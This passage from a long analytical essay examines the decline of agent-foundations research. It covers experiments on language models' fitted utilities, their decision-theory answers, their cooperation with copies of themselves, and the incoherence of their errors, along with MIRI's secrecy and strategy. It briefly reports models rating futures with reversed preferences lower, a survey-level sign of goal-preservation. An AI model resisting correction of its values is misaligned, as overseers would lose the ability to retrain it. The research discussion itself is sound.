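They first repeated the survey with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. The models then wrote essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman promised each model that a sponsor would fund a certain result if its entry won. They compared entries written for a result the model had ranked high with those written for one it had ranked low. Other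 AI models judged 8,400 such pairs without seeing the promises. The table shows how often the judges preferred the entry written for the high-ranked result, ignoring ties.

| Conditions compared | First condition won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked result promised, or low-ranked result | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort, or no plea | 76.8% |
| Model told it was "world-class", or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful result promised, or no result | 40.5% |

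The high-ranked results made no detectable difference. The models did better work when the prompt asked for it, so they were capable of it. They also wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, so they paid some attention to consequences. But Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this effect may come from that training.

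An ideal maximizer that believed the promise would have tried harder for the result it preferred. The models may not have believed it, since the sponsor existed only in the prompt. Zhou and Ackerman also mention an earlier experiment by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and which requests they refused. Still, anyone who treated the fitted utilities as the model's goals would have wrongly predicted how it would behave in the writing contest. The formula compactly describes how models answer one kind of question, but not how they decide what to do.

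Results on financial choices are similarly mixed. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), each model repeatedly chose one asset from a list showing expected returns and risks. The models ranked the assets fairly consistently, but the strength of their preferences was unstable. The instability appeared only when two assets were almost equally attractive, so a test with easy choices would have missed it.

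### Newcomb's problem and cooperation between copies

Convergence is easiest to test on problems where theories of rational choice disagree. Causal decision theory recommends the action that would cause the best results. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the results, even if it does not cause them.

Decision theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player sees a clear box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1 million or nothing, and may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A very accurate predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can no longer change what is inside. Evidential decision theory recommends taking the closed box alone, because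 people who do so usually find the million. Functional decision theory, MIRI's proposal, also recommends taking the closed box alone, but because the predictor is in effect computing the same decision as the player.

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports that leading models in early 2026 all took only the closed box. They also chose to smoke in another puzzle, in which a hidden condition causes both cancer and the urge to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Simple versions of evidential decision theory advise against smoking because it is a sign of the condition. Functional decision theory and some more careful versions of evidential decision theory recommend both taking one box and smoking, which matches the models' answers. But philosophers have written about both puzzles for decades, so a model could be repeating text from its training data.

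Results on a larger set of questions were different. In late 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to take one box. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in 2026 that more capable models also held attitudes "more favorable to EDT", or evidential decision theory. Emery Cooper, who studies decision theory, looked at 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully give the evidential answer, and judged that functional decision theory, MIRI's theory, would give the same answer as evidential theory on 13 of them. So most of the model's departures from evidential theory did not bring it closer to functional decision theory.

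Commenters have also suggested ordinary causes for the trend. Anthropic may have trained Claude on LessWrong, where writers have argued against causal decision theory for years, and other companies may have trained their models on Claude's answers. Another guess is that training models together in multiplayer games moves them away from causal decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* gives some evidence against that guess, because reinforcement learning (RL) moved a model toward causal decision theory.

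In the game from that experiment, two copies of a model each decide whether to give up one point so that the other gets two. If both do, each gains a point overall. Causal decision theory recommends keeping the point whatever the other copy does. Evidential decision theory recommends giving it up, since the other copy will probably make the same choice.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tried something closer to real encounters between AI systems, which are often similar but not identical. They had nine models play a game of this kind, the Prisoner's Dilemma, and told each how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. They also proposed a theory of how to use the number. Suppose neither player is paying, and let *b* be the chance that the other will switch if you do. With the payoffs above, switching brings you a point with probability *b* and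 costs you a point otherwise:

*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × (−1) = 2*b* − 1

This is positive when *b* is above 50%, so you should pay if the other player is more likely than not to follow you. When *b* is 0%, the theory reduces to the standard one, in which each player takes the other's choice as fixed. When *b* is 100%, the players should choose whatever is best for them to do together.

Six of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, behaved roughly as the theory predicts. They never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Their written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs, not about being kind to the other player. But GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated, even at 100% similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of its games, and stopped cooperating at higher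 levels. GPT-4o, the oldest model, chose almost at random.

The models were also easily influenced by details that should not matter to an ideal reasoner. Some cooperated less when the prompt described the players' differences instead of their similarity. Three cooperated when told that the similarity score was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. The exact rates are uncertain because each setting had only ten games, but a model that never cooperated in a setting is unlikely to always cooperate there in a larger sample.

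Recent models have not converged on one ideal theory. More capable models do tend to favor some answers that agent foundations researchers defended, which is more than the critic conceded. But the trend could have come from training data, and the models still give different answers about how to act toward an exact copy of themselves.

### Systematic errors and random ones

If a powerful AI were an ideal agent with the wrong goal, its mistakes would follow a pattern, since they would all serve that goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether real models fail like this. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. They then calculated how much of the total error was variance:

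error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model scores 0 if it always gives the same wrong answer, and 1 if its answers vary but average out to the right one.

Hägele and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Longer attempts were more erratic even among attempts at the same question, so hard questions taking longer doesn't fully explain the pattern.

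Model size had a less regular effect. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, their knowledge of where the lowest point was improved faster than their ability to move toward it steadily.

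Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a bad goal. They add that very few of the ways a system could behave amount to optimizing a fixed goal, so nobody should expect AI to become an optimizer without considerable effort. This argument is weaker than it looks, because companies do make that effort when they train AI systems specifically to complete tasks.

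The measure is also a ratio, so it is easy to misread. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger one has 10 and 20. Incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, but the larger model is more accurate, its answers vary less, and it may be closer to an ideal agent in every practical way. Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number, so an AI system that checks its own work could become much more consistent.

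Most of the tasks Hägele and colleagues used had a known right answer, and a wrong answer to a science question is weak evidence about a model's goals. They acknowledge that consistent errors could come to dominate in more capable systems if developers reward the wrong thing. Their experiments are better evidence that 2025 models lacked the steady purpose of an idealized agent than that later models will lack it.

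### Claims about any mind

Defenders of agent foundations reply that the field has always sought results that hold for any mind, whatever it is made of. The theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that such results are possible, since it applies regardless of how the agent was trained and doesn't assume that the agent is rational.

General theorems can also prove less than people think. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that many people took to mean that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that it proves only that a good controller acts predictably. Under that theorem, a controller that does the same thing in every situation could count as a model of its world.

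The outsider who criticized Altair's account of the field considers this generality a weakness. Agent foundations theories apply in the same way whatever a system's architecture, training data or tools, so the outsider thinks they are too crude to predict what any particular system will do. Another researcher answered that some questions come up with every architecture. Suppose people find activity connected with deception in a network. The network might be deceiving them, or the activity might represent deception by someone else. To tell the difference, they need a clear idea of what deception is, and they won't get one by examining more networks.

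That is a good reason to want concepts, but it is not yet evidence that agent foundations has the right ones. One critic compared the field to string theory, which studies particles at energies that nobody can reach, and asked for a prediction about current AI. A researcher offered one based on Solomonoff induction, AIXI's way of weighing every possible program. The researcher had expected language models to predict the output of random programs reasonably well without special training, and reported that they did, but called this loose evidence. The evidence is also limited to prediction, where the theory was already strongest, and does not cover choice or correction.

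Ngo wants to use the theory on neural networks. He argues that MIRI and Christiano both wrongly assumed that people would need to understand intelligence mainly to build an aligned AI from scratch. But companies could build AI by prosaic methods, and other researchers could use a deep theory to align it, perhaps while it was still in training. The phrase "prosaic AI alignment" obscures this possibility because it can mean either aligning prosaic AI or aligning AI by prosaic means.

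If Ngo is right, the success of deep learning never made the theory irrelevant, and researchers who left for that reason were mistaken. However, his proposal is still a hope about future research. In an online exchange about promising technical work, he counted game theory for many agents and accounts of agency based on causal graphs as agent foundations, and noted that neither requires direct work with language models. That may show that theory is still productive, but it doesn't show how to apply the theory to a neural network.

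Future AI may also resemble the idealized agents more than today's models do. Soares expects a messy early mind's behavior to depend on how it reflects on itself and resolves its internal conflicts. An AI that could rewrite itself might remove the inconsistencies that Kundu and colleagues found. *Foom & Doom 2* describes another path, on which AI is more like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, than like a language model. MuZero learns a model of its game and chooses moves with a separate search procedure, so it comes much closer than a language model to meeting the separability assumption.

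There is a little evidence about what models would do if they controlled their own values. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which their own preferences had reversed, and larger models tended to rate these futures lower when the change was bigger. An idealized agent would also want to protect its goals. But these were survey answers, and developers can still change the models. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, further training brought a model's tolerance for financial risk very close to the researchers' targets.

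The argument about future systems is hard to test now, so it is a poor answer to someone deciding what to work on. Even some people who value the theory don't claim it will help. An early contributor, whose work supplied the main result of a paper on Löbian cooperation, wrote in 2026 that agent foundations doesn't have much connection to aligning the AI that companies are developing. The contributor called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and left others to decide whether it deserves money. Someone who agreed and wanted to make current AI safer would have had good reason to work on something else, even if the mathematics was going well.

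## The explanation that secrecy and strategic mistakes did the damage

Some people who value agent foundations blame MIRI for the field's decline. They say that MIRI hid its research, moved its leaders to a project that failed, had a bad plan, and then told everyone that humanity's chances of survival were very low. These complaints often appear together but describe different causes. Secrecy would have deprived the program of critics and recruits. The new project would have taken away staff and attention. A bad plan would have wasted the people and money MIRI had. Public pessimism would have discouraged researchers who had never worked at MIRI.

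The failed project was the research push that MIRI began in 2017. MIRI kept it private but still published some work on agent foundations, so its history allows a rough comparison between closed and open research.

### What the 2017 push was for

In early 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to several new projects, which grew out of separate ideas by Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Fallenstein had begun work on a forerunner around 2015.

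In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described the aims only in outline. The most ambitious was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by adjusting their numbers in small steps to reduce their errors. MIRI wanted a method that worked on as wide a range of problems but that people could understand and direct. The researchers also wanted to design some parts of thinking in a way people could follow, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI. And they planned computer experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had tested that way.

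Much of the work was writing software to test ideas, often in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares did not expect MIRI's methods to compete with ordinary machine learning at tasks such as sorting pictures of cats any time soon. He judged the new work, like agent foundations, by whether it made the researchers less confused. He thought anyone who saw no value in logical induction would probably see none in this work either.

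MIRI liked the new projects partly because more people could work on them. Until then, the only way it knew to speed up its research was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician who shared its taste in problems. Soares believed good engineers could now contribute too. MIRI looked for people with the skills of a top Google programmer, but did not require a doctorate or experience in machine learning. It helped run four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists, partly to find recruits. MIRI announced that Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer, had joined the team. Hiring was slow at first. In 2017 MIRI had set a goal of adding ten researchers over the next two years, and by late November 2018 it had added two.

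Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research "to die soon". He also reported that, while working on the push, he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of an agent foundations problem: how an agent can trust successors that reason as it does. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", but admitted that he no longer spent much time writing papers. MIRI did not mention this paper when it reviewed its public research two years later.

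### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

In November 2018 Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would be nondisclosed by default, meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually for a particular safety benefit. The Axios article *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction the news site had yet seen to worries about publishing dangerous research.

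One of MIRI's reasons for secrecy was that a discovery about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper limit to show how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it could not speed up AI. Probability theory, by contrast, helped researchers invent modern machine learning. Soares thought it was very hard to predict which of the two a new idea about alignment would resemble.

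He also thought this uncertainty was making MIRI's researchers less creative. They avoided ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, possibly including the ones they most needed. At retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private, researchers reported they could think more freely. The new policy let them have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to share.

The remaining reasons were about time. MIRI was in a hurry, explaining half-formed ideas took effort, and Soares doubted that many outsiders benefited from the explanations. He compared MIRI's research to the laboratory notes of Michael Faraday, who discovered much about electricity and magnetism but could not state it mathematically. Most physicists could ignore the notes and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to turn them into a few equations.

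Soares also expected secrecy to have "substantial" drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers. Other people's research would benefit less from MIRI's, and MIRI would get less feedback from them. Donors would have less to judge it by, and keeping secrets would take work. MIRI planned to work on the recruiting problem and was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, but it expected to face the other drawbacks in full.

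MIRI's leaders were therefore aware of the damage that critics describe, but they may have underestimated it, and some readers said so at the time. Bensinger (2018) posted the announcement on LessWrong as *On MIRI's new research directions*, and one reader there called the policy a very bad strategy for building a research field, though a sensible one for an institute that cared only about its own progress. Another pointed out that the people who would make the eventual breakthroughs might still be students learning the subject from MIRI's work, and that even rough notes would help them. A researcher planning a dissertation on related problems worried about spending years rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

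The discussion also gave a small example of the criticism MIRI was forgoing through secrecy. One reader doubted that any replacement for neural networks could be much simpler, because recognizing a cat is complicated whatever method a machine uses. This is a serious objection to the push's main aim. But MIRI had published only general themes, so the reader had to guess at what an alternative might look like and could not say whether MIRI's approach had this flaw.

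### Secrets between colleagues

Secrecy inside MIRI began before the public policy. Jessica Taylor worked there from 2015 to 2017 and contributed to reflective oracles and logical induction. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she wrote that many colleagues had secret projects in 2017 and that she learned almost nothing about them. By her account, researchers were told not even to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. She also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive.

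Most of the essay is about mental health, and readers disagreed strongly about how far MIRI was responsible. They disagreed less about the secrecy. Soares thought Taylor was reporting her memories truthfully but had misunderstood several conversations. He recalled that researchers had themselves asked for closed projects, then argued at length about what to keep private, down to the names of the people on each project. He had told them to come to him with any difficulties because he wanted them to get back to research. Taylor replied that she had heard the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from above, and had complained about it. She thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards.

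One reader thought it "seems nuts" for a research group to keep secrets from its own members. MIRI's supposed advantage was that its people understood the alignment problem, and they could hardly use that advantage if they needed permission to talk to each other. Another reader answered that armies and intelligence agencies also tell people only what they need to know, since even trustworthy people sometimes let a secret slip.

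That is a good argument for protecting a finished weapon design, but a weaker one for early research, where nobody yet knows who needs to know what. Secrecy was especially likely to hurt agent foundations researchers, since there were so few of them and their problems overlapped. Taylor's account is therefore the most direct evidence that secrecy affected the open program as well as the closed one. But neither Taylor nor Soares named a result that the program missed because of secrecy.

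### The verdict of December 2020

In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the project but disappointment with its concrete results. A year later, in its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that "neither Eliezer nor I have sufficient hope in it" to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, chosen a problem that was too hard, or started from a flawed theory. They had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly.

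Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the underlying theory.

The verdict covered unpublished research into new foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent. It did not cover agent foundations, although people sometimes think it did. When one reader wrote that MIRI was giving up on its current approach to agent foundations, a MIRI employee replied that the institute was cutting back the research directions it had begun in 2017, "not scaling back work on the set of projects linked to agent foundations". The employee used "agent foundations" to mean work on the 2014 agenda and on embedded agency.

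The reader explained that they had used "agent foundations" to mean any research that seeks a basic understanding of agency. In that wider sense, the push was agent foundations too, and Soares had called it "quite contiguous" with the older work. The push's failure could reasonably make someone less hopeful about the whole approach. But the reader was wrong to conclude that MIRI had abandoned the older program.

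MIRI usually distinguished between the two programs itself. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), it specified that it was scaling back the directions described in 2018, and in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), Bourgon again wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". But in its message to donors at the end of 2024, MIRI said more loosely that it had scaled back its alignment research after 2020, so someone who read only that message would not have known that there were two programs.

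### What the open and closed programs produced

MIRI published agent foundations research throughout these years. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) listed *Embedded Agency* and several new posts on decision theory in the same month that Soares announced the nondisclosure policy. MIRI named Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public work of 2020. That year, Demski published a revised argument against causal decision theory and criticized the usual way of defining utility functions. Kosoy and Alex Appel published a journal paper on how to estimate quantities that would take too long to compute.

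MIRI listed no comparable result from the push. The push had more engineers and the personal attention of both Soares and Yudkowsky, but it ended more than three years before the agent foundations team did. One would expect this if secrecy harms research by keeping critics away, but also if the push was simply a riskier project. Soares could not say why it failed, and no outsider has seen enough of it to say whether better criticism would have saved it.

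The two programs were also less separate than their labels suggest. MIRI said that most of the work outside the push was nondisclosed by default too, and that the published part was unrepresentative. It is unclear which program infra-Bayesianism belonged to. MIRI listed it among the parallel programs in 2020, but an employee later traced Kosoy's funding to the 2017 program. If the employee was right, the push did produce one well-known public result.

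Even so, secrecy explains little of the decline in agent foundations. Agent foundations stopped being MIRI's main work in early 2017, more than a year before MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy. MIRI closed the team in 2024, after MIRI's leaders had spent 2021 and 2022 publishing many of their views. Between the announcement and the closure, the researchers could publish if they wanted to. One MIRI-funded researcher wrote that the policy had no direct effect on them and that they made the vast majority of their work public, apart from some undeveloped early ideas.

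The main channel for recruiting mathematicians also stayed open. In the summer of 2018, MIRI took on six interns and 30 summer fellows, and Soares recommended both programs to mathematicians interested in agent foundations.

Secrecy could still have hurt the program indirectly. When MIRI adopted the policy, it also encouraged researchers to worry less about making their public work appealing or easy to follow. Outsiders noticed that MIRI had become quiet. In 2021, someone arguing that MIRI was not an advocacy group said that it "basically hasn't said anything for the last 4 years". MIRI had in fact published agent foundations work in that time, but a newcomer with the same impression might never have looked for it.

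### Outputs that a donor could not judge

The silence also made MIRI hard to evaluate. In 2025 a prospective donor asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and spending over the previous several years. The donor accepted that some projects might be too dangerous to describe, but suggested that MIRI could at least list each project's type and the hours spent on it.

A MIRI employee replied that people made too much of the nondisclosure policy. The employee said MIRI did not publish full lists because it wanted to be free to try unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one, and that it was asking for money only from donors who were comfortable with that. The donor answered that other charities whose plans changed just as much still explained what they had achieved, and asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded.

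The employee personally thought the agent foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time", because it produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also thought a large research push had been the right bet, even though it led to essentially nothing. They dated this push to 2020 and 2021, so it may have been the end of the 2017 work or something that followed it.

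The donor's complaint was fair, since nobody can compare MIRI with other charities on the basis of an employee's impressions. But it does little to explain why agent foundations shrank, because by 2025 the team had been gone for more than a year, and MIRI had not been short of money when it closed the team. The employee's answer is more useful as evidence about secrecy, because the project the employee considered a success was the one that outsiders could read about.

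### Staff and leaders who moved to the push

The push took important people away from a program that already depended on very few. Fallenstein and Soares, who had both written papers for Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, supplied ideas for the push, and Soares made it his main research. Garrabrant, Demski and Kosoy produced most of the program's best-known later work.

Agent foundations also lost priority for new money and staff. A MIRI employee later said that the leaders made sure a research idea got funding if it had even a "tiny scrap of hope" and nobody else was paying for it, and that they put everything MIRI had into an idea with "a significant amount of hope". The push met the higher standard from 2017 to 2020, while agent foundations continued as one of several smaller programs. Under this approach, only one program at a time was likely to grow.

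However, the push came partly from doubts about agent foundations. Soares favored it because only a rare kind of mathematician could contribute to the older work, which also gave researchers fewer signs of where to go next. Without the push, MIRI's leaders would still have had those doubts and might have looked for something else to do.

Events after 2020 also count against the push as the main cause. If it had merely drawn people away from agent foundations, some of them should have gone back when it failed. Instead, MIRI's leaders spent two years looking for a new plan and kept the agent foundations team at the same size. Although the push can explain why the program did not grow between 2017 and 2020, it cannot explain why Soares and Yudkowsky did not return to agent foundations when they were free to.

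### Whether MIRI planned to build the AI itself

Wei Dai thinks MIRI's strategy was already wrong much earlier. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he criticizes MIRI's plan, around 2013, to build a "Friendly AI", a system powerful enough to change the world and designed to benefit people. Dai expects defenders to say that nobody knew how hard alignment would be, so the plan was worth trying in case alignment was easy. He grants that this can sound plausible, since MIRI dropped the plan mainly because of new evidence about the difficulty.

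Dai thought a larger grant from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have funded this plan. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still intended to pursue it then. Dai answered that he could not remember MIRI clearly retracting it until much later, and that Taylor had told him MIRI was trying to recruit people for a serious push toward AGI.

Taylor's essay supports part of this. She wrote that MIRI's task was to create a formal theory of values and decisions that would help it develop Friendly AI before the rest of the world could build AGI. But Soares said that she had misunderstood him on a related point. He had said that his best concrete idea was an AI that could design technology for copying a human mind, though he was not very confident that it would work. He wanted every group building AGI to think about such plans, and did not mean that MIRI in particular had to carry them out. By 2016, MIRI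 was also shifting from the idea of an AI that would look after the whole future to one that would do a single limited task. Another participant in the earlier debates described MIRI's 2013 strategy as mostly doing mathematics and getting academic mathematicians interested in it.

The evidence suggests that MIRI's leaders took the possibility of building advanced AI seriously, but it does not show that they had a settled plan to do so in 2016. Ngo suspected that Dai was overstating their intentions.

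Ngo's main defense was still that the plan would have failed harmlessly if MIRI never solved agent foundations. He added that if MIRI did solve them, its researchers would understand agency much better and could decide more wisely what to do next.

Dai had questioned a similar argument years before. *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* quotes Carl Shulman, who argued that one purpose of a small team was to have people who could abandon a design if they could not show it was safe. Dai pointed out that philosophers have taken many steps in the right direction but have almost never solved a major problem so completely that they all agree. A team might therefore wrongly believe it had solved alignment.

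The end of the push is some evidence for Ngo and Shulman's view, since Soares and Yudkowsky stopped working on their own ideas after about four years and said so publicly. But Dai was worried about a project that appeared to have worked, which is harder to abandon than one that has stalled.

Neither side of this argument explains much about why agent foundations shrank. A risky plan to build AI could have been bad for the world but good for the program, because agent foundations was the plan's first step. The plan may have harmed the program by making secrecy seem necessary, as one reader of Taylor's essay argued, since a small group trying to build AGI before anyone else could not tell its rivals how. The plan also made the theory a means of building safe AI, so leaders who valued it for that purpose had less reason to support it once they no longer expected to build such an AI.

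### Mistakes in running the research

Other criticisms concern how MIRI did its research. In a comment on Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment*, Vanessa Kosoy said that MIRI had made important progress in agent foundations but had missed a chance to do much more. She blamed an echo chamber, the lasting influence of the founders' ideas, and poor organization. She also thought MIRI had paid too little attention to existing research, especially learning theory, complexity theory (which studies how much computation problems require), and control theory.

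MIRI had funded Kosoy for years, so she was well placed to judge. She wrote that she had mostly not felt comfortable saying such things while MIRI was paying her, although nobody there had pressured her to keep quiet. MIRI may therefore have missed some criticism from its own researchers for reasons unrelated to the nondisclosure policy.

She added that in 2016, when MIRI was still publishing freely, outside reviewers for Open Philanthropy had already pointed out that it neglected other people's research. In her view, this attitude reinforced itself, so the criticism made little difference. If she is right, more openness after 2018 would not have been enough, because MIRI also needed to act on criticism.

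*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* describes different problems on a later project that Soares supervised. Kwa was frustrated by a lack of concrete problems and asked what else Soares would approve of. Their two ideas were to build a system with visible workings that could solve Winograd schemas (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to) and to understand how neural networks transfer style. Kwa worked on these on and off for a few months without much progress. Soares then said he had never been very excited about either. Kwa also thought the project needed someone with more research experience. This was not the agent foundations team, so the account shows only that Soares could be a difficult supervisor for people who needed guidance.

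These criticisms explain slow progress better than they explain the closure. MIRI's leaders closed the team because they had lost hope in its work. Poor organization could have contributed to that loss of hope by reducing the number of results, but Garrabrant, Demski and Kosoy were productive under the same management, and MIRI praised the team's work even when it closed the team.

### What the declaration of defeat did

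In her comment on Wentworth's essay, Kosoy also blamed MIRI's apparent admission of defeat for turning many people against every similar approach. She thought such extreme pessimism could lead people to ignore MIRI too. They might reason that if MIRI was right, everyone was doomed whatever they did, so they might as well assume it was wrong. Kosoy thought MIRI was overconfident, because people understand too little about AI and agency to be sure of anything, including failure.

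People reasoned this way in an online exchange about less popular approaches to AI safety. One participant noted that MIRI had enough money to keep funding technical research but had decided it was not worth funding. He or she thought that anyone considering similar work owed some deference to leaders with so much experience. Another participant agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky about the research MIRI had paid for, but saw no reason to extend their judgment to all agent foundations research and was still hopeful about natural abstractions.

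The second participant had the better argument. MIRI's leaders were judging whether particular work could succeed in the time they thought was left. In the same update that announced the failure of the push, MIRI also wrote that its research leaders remained "quite pessimistic about most alignment proposals" from other groups. Someone who gave up agent foundations out of respect for their judgment should therefore have been just as doubtful about the prosaic alignment work that most of the field was doing.

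Newcomers might have taken MIRI's doubts about agent foundations seriously even if they dismissed its criticism of prosaic alignment as bias. Founders who criticize a rival program may only be defending their own, but when they lose faith in their own program, they are admitting something they would rather not believe.

MIRI's pessimism probably did some damage in this way, but the amount is unknown. Committed researchers such as Kosoy, Demski and Garrabrant all continued to work on agent foundations despite it. It would have had the most influence on students choosing their first research topic, and no one has surveyed them about why they chose something else.

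## The explanation that short timelines made slow theory unaffordable

MIRI's leaders said they closed the agent foundations team because its research would take too long. A theory that takes decades to work out is little use if someone builds a dangerous AI system in ten years. On this account, people came to expect advanced AI sooner, so they moved from theory to work they could finish earlier, or to campaigns to slow AI down.

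A short timeline, meaning a forecast that AI will soon match or exceed human abilities, is not enough to explain why the research shrank. If a larger team could finish the theory in five years, the natural response to a short timeline would be to hire one. The explanation also has to include a reason why hiring would not help.

### Research that more people cannot speed up

Soares gave such a reason in an essay on serial research time, the calendar time that research needs because each step depends on the last. In his hypothetical example, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time, but research that brings AGI two years closer would leave too little,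 even if it also completed all 900 person-years of divisible work.

Soares was answering AI researchers who said that their work made AI more capable but helped alignment even more. They expected many talented people to turn to alignment once a dangerous system was close. He replied that many people could study how a strange new mind behaves, but they could not quickly find the right concepts for thinking about minds. He doubted that anyone could have produced something like general relativity without spending years rebuilding the basic ideas. Fields also tend to form around slightly wrong concepts, which a new generation learns well enough to replace. If alignment needs three such rounds, Soares thought, five years will not be enough, and even 25 would be fast.

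In another essay, Soares observed that leading alignment researchers rarely speed each other up. Yudkowsky, Christiano, Wentworth and Kosoy each went in a different direction. Helpers might double one researcher's speed, but if every direction takes 30 years, adding more directions does not bring the first solution closer. Soares had tried several ways to get such people to lead work in the same direction, but failed.

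One reader agreed, estimating that new academic fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature and that alignment was 10 to 15 years old. Another asked whether anyone had estimated how much of the research was serial, and got no answer. The argument relies on analogies with the history of science, and the program's own record is hard to interpret. For example, the ten-year wait for an extension of reflective oracles may have happened only because too few people were working on the problem.

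Soares wanted more people to work on agent foundations, which he considered much more serial than most alignment work, though he was too pessimistic to want humanity to rely on it. Serial work needs to start early because hiring more people later can't make up for lost time. Its serial nature becomes a reason to stop only when the work seems impossible to finish in time.

### MIRI's forecasts from 2017 to 2023

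Timelines already influenced MIRI's plans in 2017, when it moved its main effort away from agent foundations. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, its research staff gave AGI a moderately higher chance of arriving before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, which changed which lines of research they expected to produce results in time. But they still thought there was a good chance that nobody would have built AGI by then. The project MIRI chose was not quick either, since it included the search for an alternative to gradient descent. Timelines may have contributed to the decision, but they are unlikely to have been the main cause.

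By 2023 the forecasts were much shorter. That fall MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI, using a definition from the forecasting website Metaculus. Most answers were under 10 years and the median was 9, but one answer of 52 years pulled the mean up to 14.6.

Some people at MIRI found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected. They already had short timelines, and the new models made it more plausible to them that developers would need few or no new ideas to build AI able to destroy the world. Bourgon wrote in the 2024 strategy update that MIRI had become more pessimistic that alignment research would "have time to bear fruit" unless new policies gave it more time.

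MIRI's hopes for policy rose in the same year. Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large new AI training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

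Until then, MIRI had thought a technical solution more likely than an effective international agreement. Bourgon still considered policy work "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to work. In April 2024, MIRI attributed the change both to less hope of solving alignment in time and to more hope of an agreement to halt frontier AI development, so timelines account for only part of the new strategy. Better prospects for policy can explain why MIRI hired policy staff, but not why it closed a small team it could afford to keep.

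Yudkowsky may have lost hope long before 2023 that alignment would be solved in time. In a discussion of Ngo's history of the field, a commenter quoted Yudkowsky from an interview: "I did my crying in 2015". The commenter took this to mean he had realized that superintelligence would come before a solution to alignment. If that is right, he kept sponsoring the team for about nine years while expecting it to run out of time.

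### A worked example

One reader of Soares's essay gave an illustrative example in which solving alignment had three parts, each of which took at least five years and could start only after the previous one was finished. The work would take at least 15 years, however many people worked on it.

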